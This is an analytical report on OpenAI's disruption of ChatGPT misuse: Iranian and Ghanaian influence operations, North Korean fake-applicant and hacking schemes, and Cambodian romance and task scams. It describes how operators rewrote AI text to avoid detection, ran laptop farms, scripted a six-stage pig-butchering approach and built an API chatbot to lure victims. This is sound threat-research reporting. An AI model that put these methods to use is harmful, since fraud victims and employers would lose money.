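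Some of the users turned to ChatGPT for propaganda only occasionally and more often asked for help with materials for teaching English and Spanish. Investigators had previously attributed Iranian activity to people with a background in teaching English. It is therefore plausible that the propaganda was part-time or freelance work, though the users could equally have been full-time propagandists who taught as a second job.

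The account that connected the two networks was also the one whose published articles OpenAI could match only as likely rewrites of ChatGPT's text. OpenAI suspected that the operator rewrote the text several times, possibly to avoid detection, though ordinary editing for style could have the same result. An investigator who searches the web for a model's exact sentences will miss such articles. Comparing texts by meaning can find them, but it shows only how likely two texts are to be related, whereas an exact match would be nearly conclusive.

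As in the earlier operations, the content favoured Iran, Hamas and the Palestinian cause and opposed Israel and the United States. When Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria collapsed in December 2024, the operators praised him and denied reports that he was unpopular.

Few people saw this activity. On 16 January 2025, al-Sarira's X account had 157 followers and followed 895 accounts. Its tweets typically received fewer than ten reactions, if any. OpenAI put the activity at the low end of Category 2.

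### Empowering Ghana

The Ghanaian operation looked far more popular than the Iranian one, but most of its followers were probably fake. It centred on a website called Empowering Ghana, which was presented as the site of a youth initiative. The site covered only Ghana, but its contact page listed an address in Australia, an apparently invalid phone number and a link to a website plugin company.

The operators used ChatGPT to write articles for the site and posts for its accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and other platforms. Most of the material supported Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia in the presidential election of 7 December 2024 or criticised his opponent, the former president John Mahama. OpenAI linked the activity to DigitSol, a firm with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana, but did not say how it made the link or who, if anyone, hired the firm. The material's support for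 Bawumia is not evidence that his campaign paid for it.

OpenAI worked out how much of the response was genuine by comparing the number of comments on the Instagram account's posts with the number the operators generated. Many posts had 30 to 32 comments, all in favour of Bawumia. The operators regularly asked ChatGPT for batches of 30, and OpenAI sometimes found a complete batch under one post, all from a single account. That leaves at most two comments that other people might have written.

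The Instagram account had about 900,000 followers. According to Instagram's transparency information, 54% of them, or roughly 486,000 accounts, also followed one account about Australian legislation. OpenAI thought it more likely that someone had artificially inflated the following than that so many people interested in Ghanaian politics had found the same account on Australian law, but could not prove it from public information.

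The remaining 414,000 Instagram followers may not be real either. They outnumber the operation's 1,535 followers on X by about 270 to one. The operation may have been better suited to Instagram, but its YouTube channel also had only about 1,500 subscribers, and its typical videos drew only tens or low hundreds of views or other responses.

The fake popularity might have been meant to attract real voters, or to impress a paying client, if there was one. OpenAI found no mainstream media coverage that amplified the content and rated the operation a 2. Empowering Ghana would have looked like one of the most successful operations in the report if OpenAI had taken the Instagram figures at face value.

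OpenAI disrupted the operation in November and banned its ChatGPT accounts before the vote, but its website and social media accounts apparently kept publishing until 8 December, the day after the election. Bawumia lost to Mahama, but the result doesn't measure the operation's effect, because propaganda can win votes for a candidate who still loses, and many other factors affect a national result.

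A second network supported the same side in the election. Dimitriadis described 171 fake X accounts in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation*, a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The accounts used ChatGPT to promote the New Patriotic Party, the ruling party that had nominated Bawumia, and to demean its rival. OpenAI's account of Empowering Ghana does not mention this network. Supporting the same party and using the same tool is not enough evidence to attribute the 171 accounts to DigitSol.

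### Data Center Bandwagon

Data Center Bandwagon, a Chinese case from June 2026, resembles Sponsored Discontent in its subjects but not in how it distributed its material. Its operators posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to turn local reporting about a power grid operator's auctions into comments and comic strips, which fake accounts posted on X with links to genuine news stories. Reuters dated the activity to late 2025 and early 2026.

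Like the Sponsored Discontent operator, they combined criticism of American conditions with attacks on Chinese dissidents. They asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

OpenAI found no evidence that this campaign achieved "meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", and did not give it a number on the Breakout Scale. In the same report, OpenAI rated the other campaign, Tech and Tariffs, as Category 1. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that neither campaign appeared to have been effective.

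Both Chinese operations had fluent text on topics that people already cared about. The clearest difference is that Sponsored Discontent placed its text in established newspapers, while Data Center Bandwagon relied mainly on accounts that had to build their own audience. Data Center Bandwagon's operators seem to have recognised this problem. They drafted messages urging a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer in the United States to talk about America's "dark side", which would have given them access to an existing audience. One of their work reports also proposed combining ordinary Facebook posts with paid advertisements, though OpenAI did not report whether they bought any.

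## Job fraud, hacking and scams linked to North Korea and Cambodia

The useful measures for the four remaining cases in the February 2025 report would be the money lost and the computers broken into, because a fraudster can succeed with a single employer or victim and doesn't need the audience that an influence operation does. OpenAI could see very little of these losses or break-ins.

### A false applicant, from CV to company laptop

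American prosecutors say North Korea raises money for its weapons programmes by placing IT workers in remote jobs under false identities. The accounts in OpenAI's employment case seemed to support such a scheme, and their operators used ChatGPT at every step.

They began by creating a CV, an online profile and a cover letter for a fictitious applicant, often tailored to one job advertisement. They also invented people to recommend the applicant and vouch for them in reference checks. During interviews, whoever played the applicant appears to have used ChatGPT to answer technical and behavioural questions. OpenAI did not see the operators use its speech tools, so they probably read written answers aloud.

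Some employers apparently hired these applicants. The users then asked ChatGPT to write code, solve technical problems and draft messages to co-workers, so an employer may have received usable work from someone with a false name and history. They also had ChatGPT write excuses for behaviour that could give them away, such as avoiding video calls, working at strange hours or logging in from a country the company did not allow.

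An employer that believes it has hired someone in the United States will send the company laptop to an American address and may notice if it connects from abroad. The operators therefore wrote social media posts to recruit people who would receive a laptop and keep it running at home. The worker could then control it from another country with remote access software, while to the employer it appeared to connect from an American home. The operators also looked for people willing to lend their identities so that applicants could pass background checks. At least one post seemed designed to recruit Americans who would not know what they were supporting.

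OpenAI said the operators' methods matched those Microsoft and Google had tied to a scheme potentially connected to North Korea, but it could not determine the operators' nationality or location. They used VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from, and internet phone numbers that mostly appeared to be American. Matching methods are weaker evidence than matching accounts or payments, because other fraudsters can copy a method that works.

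### Core operators and contractors

In June 2025 Nimmo and colleagues described newer accounts and divided their users into two likely types, core operators and contractors. The earlier accounts had produced CVs by hand, but the core operators tried to automate this with scripts that generated consistent work histories and references. They also looked for ways to track many applications at once and wrote advertisements to recruit contractors. The contractors filled in applications and drafted messages asking the core operators about pay and which false identity to use.

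Some of the contractors may have been in Africa, posing as applicants, while others ran laptops in North America. Using contractors makes it even harder to judge nationality from a ChatGPT account, since the user may be a freelancer who has never been to North Korea. It also means that banning a contractor's account may not affect the people in charge.

Evidence from outside OpenAI has since confirmed much of the method. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell that used AI in job interviews and relied on a US laptop farm, a home where a helper keeps several employers' computers online. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against 14 people and searches of more than 40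 known or suspected laptop farms in Texas. Prosecutors allege that the group held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and collected about $3 million. One helper allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online.

The searches and the charges may concern different groups. The Justice Department did not answer when asked whether they were linked, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026).

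The methods described in the FBI's updated advice on the scheme resemble the activity OpenAI had seen on its own service. North Korean workers now pay Americans to attend interviews and take drug tests, and some pass the work itself to freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria. In June 2025 some OpenAI users were researching video capture equipment to help them pass identity checks in live meetings. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, found that since May 2026 the workers had been disguising video capture cards as webcams. These similarities make OpenAI's suspicion of a North Korean link more credible, though they don't show who ran the accounts banned in 2025.

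### The hacking accounts

In a separate hacking case, OpenAI found the accounts after a tip from an unnamed industry partner. Some used methods consistent with those of Kimsuky, a known North Korean hacking group. Others were potentially related to an actor that "a credible source" had linked to APT38, another such group. The APT38 connection is weaker because it depends on an unnamed source's judgement as well as OpenAI's.

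The users wanted help with code to access and remotely control other people's computers. They also researched phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information) and were particularly interested in cryptocurrency investors. OpenAI considered this mix of hacking and financial interest typical of North Korean groups.

While asking ChatGPT for help debugging code for Mac computers, an operator revealed web addresses where malicious files were stored for use in attacks. Security vendors did not appear to know about these files. OpenAI removed identifying details from the addresses and submitted them to an online scanning service where security companies can obtain suspicious files. Several vendors then updated their software to detect the files on customers' machines.

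This protected people who had never used ChatGPT. It also did more than an account ban could have, since the operators could have continued debugging elsewhere. The protection may not last, because attackers can alter their files or write new ones. OpenAI did not publish the addresses, so readers cannot identify the files or tell whether anyone had already been infected.

### "No novel capability" and the attacks of late 2026

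OpenAI concluded that its models had either refused the hackers' requests or given them nothing new, since most of the requests concerned information that was already public. This conclusion applies to the models available up to February 2025.

OpenAI reached the same conclusion eight months later. In October 2025 Nimmo and colleagues reported on Korean-speaking users who had asked for help with malware and phishing emails. The users' activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that Trellix, a security company, had tied to North Korea. OpenAI could not independently confirm who ran the accounts, and found no evidence that its models had written the malicious files used in that campaign. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that all the cases showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according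 to the American television station WPTV.

By late 2026, efficiency alone had become a serious problem. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* covers "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks with far less human direction. Security teams originally built these frameworks to test their own defences. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers now combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

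The NCSC's findings are compatible with OpenAI's. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. But the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run, so they can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection within minutes. Asking whether a model offers anything novel misses this kind of harm, because attackers can cause it by trying a familiar method against thousands of organisations.

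In February 2025 the suspected North Korean users asked ChatGPT to fix separate pieces of code, and it could refuse. When attackers run an open model inside an attack framework, a company like OpenAI has no account to ban. The NCSC described attackers in general and did not attribute the rise to North Korea, but the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework attracting the most attention. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risks for every organisation.

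### Pig butchering: from golf to a blocked withdrawal

The romance scammers in the February 2025 report mainly used ChatGPT as a translator. They appeared to work in Chinese and to write to their targets mostly in Japanese or English. Their profiles on Facebook, Instagram and X showed a young woman, and at least some of the pictures came from real models or influencers. They looked for men who seemed to be over 40, often doctors or other medical professionals, and frequently replied to posts about golf, some of them months or years old.

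OpenAI reconstructed six stages from the messages:

1. The scammer comments publicly on the target's post, often ending with a question to invite a reply.
2. The two start chatting, probably in direct messages.
3. Within days, the scammer suggests moving to a more secure messaging app, for instance because "she" does not trust social media.
4. The messages become affectionate and intimate. If the man asks for photographs, the scammer makes excuses.
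5. The scammer boasts of large profits from currencies, cryptocurrency or gold, often thanks to a relative who works in finance, and offers to teach the target.
6. The scammer persuades the target to put money into a trading app and praises his supposed profits. When he tries to withdraw them, there is always an obstacle, such as another fee.

The scammers prepared for the fifth stage from the beginning. They gave ChatGPT detailed biographies of the invented woman that covered her education, job and hobbies and typically mentioned that she dabbled in online investment. They could also ask for a reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. A scammer who spoke no Japanese could therefore hold a long and fairly consistent conversation with a man in Japan.

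Meta traced related activity to a Cambodian scam compound that it described as "newly stood up". Scam compounds are sites where criminal groups house and supervise large numbers of people who work on frauds. Meta's finding showed that the accounts probably belonged to a new and organised business, which OpenAI could not easily have learned from the chats.

A year later, OpenAI described the targets as American men in their forties, which is narrower than the evidence in its original report. That report gave their age as "over 40", did not give a nationality and listed Japanese among the main languages.

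### The task scam: $300 a day and an "activation fee"

OpenAI began investigating the task scam after a tip from Meta. The accounts translated between Urdu and English, but OpenAI did not say whether it was the scammers or their targets who spoke Urdu.

The scam began with a job advertisement from a "recruiter", offering, for example, $300 a day plus bonuses for a few hours of remote work. A "mentor" then contacted anyone interested, claimed to represent a luxury brand and said the job was to write five-star reviews. The scammers had websites that imitated such brands and sometimes asked ChatGPT to proofread the sites. If a target was suspicious, the mentor might claim to have fallen for a scam before and promise that this offer was safe.

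Training usually took place on the messaging app Telegram. The target received a "training account" and had to complete 25 to 35 reviews a day while the account showed rapidly growing earnings. The mentor might then offer a rare "special" task with a larger bonus. Once the balance was high enough, the target had to pay an "activation fee" to withdraw it. The mentor suggested borrowing from friends or family if necessary. With people who refused, the mentor became aggressive and warned they would lose everything they had earned. Those who paid heard new excuses and, often, demands for more money.

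By this point the target had worked for days and could see a balance that seemed to be theirs, so the fee looked small in comparison. The balance was fake, and victims generally lost both the promised earnings and the money they had paid.

### Why nobody can give a total

Many of the scammers' chats failed. Some targets in the romance scam recognised the fraud or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some of the public comments got no response. In the task scam, mentors asked ChatGPT to help them find out why a target had stopped writing. OpenAI inferred that few of the people the scammers contacted ever paid.

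The scams may still have been profitable. Messages cost little to send, and if the sums in the romance chats were real, money from a few victims could cover the cost of many failed attempts. OpenAI cited the conversations and online reports as signs that some people had put money into the task scam.

Neither source is enough to calculate total losses, because an amount mentioned in a chat could be a request, a promise or a false balance. The proportion of successful chats would also be misleading, because a victim who keeps talking for weeks produces far more text to translate than someone who leaves after two messages. Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and police forces could get closer to a figure if they could match their records to the same operation.

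### "Ping, zing, sting"

In June 2025 Nimmo and colleagues reduced the long sequences of the February cases to three steps. Scammers make first contact (the "ping"), arouse enthusiasm or another strong emotion (the "zing"), and take the money (the "sting"). They introduced these terms to describe Wrong Number, another task scam that probably came from Cambodia. Its operators had texted an apparently random set of British phone numbers, including one belonging to an OpenAI investigator.

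| Scam | Ping | Zing | Sting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig butchering | Comment on a post about golf | Romance and stories of investment profits | Deposit in a trading app, then fees |
| February 2025 task scam | Advertisement for well-paid remote work | Rising balance in a training account | "Activation fee" |
| Wrong Number | Text message offering high pay | Talk of bonuses, sometimes a small real payment | Deposit, cryptocurrency purchase or "handling fee" |

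Wrong Number offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, while some online sellers charged less than $10 for a thousand likes. The operators used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and at least six other languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole, which evidently made it easy to try the same fraud in many countries.

In October 2025 OpenAI applied the three steps to scams from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and widened the "zing" to include panic about an imminent loss. One of the Cambodian operations invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen supposed investors discussed their trades. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it in one block. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had made false reports.

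The three steps are useful for warning people because they are easy to remember and describe what a target experiences, but they help investigators less. They would fit many frauds from before the internet and cannot be used to link two operations. OpenAI found that most scammers were adding AI to existing methods, mainly to translate and write more quickly.

### The chatbot in "Date Bait"

Date Bait, a scam that OpenAI reported in February 2026, automated more of the conversation. It was a romance and task scam, very likely from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men. Its operators targeted men interested in luxury and used "golf" as one of their advertising keywords. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked men what kind of woman and relationship they wanted, and sent them to Telegram.

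The scammers built the automated part with OpenAI's API, which lets customers connect a model to their own software. In the February 2025 scams, a person had to copy messages into ChatGPT and copy the answers back. With the chatbot, nobody had to do this during the first conversation, when most of the people who reply are likely to drop out. On Telegram, human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside further automation. A "mentor" then took over and pressed the target to pay for a series of "missions". Finally, the scammers invented one last fee and blocked the target.

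The scammers also used ChatGPT to run their business. They had it translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and prepare daily reports on how much they might extract from each target, an amount they called the "kill" value. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation.

OpenAI estimated that the operation was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but elsewhere in the case study it wrote only that the scammers may have been interacting with hundreds of targets at a time. The second statement is easier to support because it does not assume that the targets paid. OpenAI also identified the targeted advertisements as a key reason people responded, so it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

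The people typing the scam messages may be victims themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a Cambodian network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but the records are consistent with reports that criminal groups in the region lure people with job offers and then force them to commit fraud.

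### Spotting scams with ChatGPT

OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT prevents fraud. In October 2025 Nimmo and colleagues estimated that people used it to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. They wrote that people sought such help millions of times a month, and that the model had correctly identified scams from every fraud operation in their report.

Many people plausibly paste a suspicious message into ChatGPT and receive good advice, but the ratio is harder to interpret. "Up to" makes three the upper limit, and the report does not explain how OpenAI counted either kind of use. Scammers have reason to hide their activity, and a request to translate a friendly message looks harmless on its own. OpenAI has therefore probably missed more of the fraudulent uses than of the protective ones, which would make the true ratio lower.

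The two published figures also imply a large amount of abuse. If "millions" means at least two million and both figures count the same kind of use, a ratio of no more than three to one would mean at least about 670,000 uses a month for scams. The ratio cannot show whether ChatGPT prevents more losses than it causes, because one person may check a text message they would have ignored anyway, while another may lose their savings in a chat that ChatGPT translated for a scammer. Only OpenAI has the conversations needed to check the estimate.
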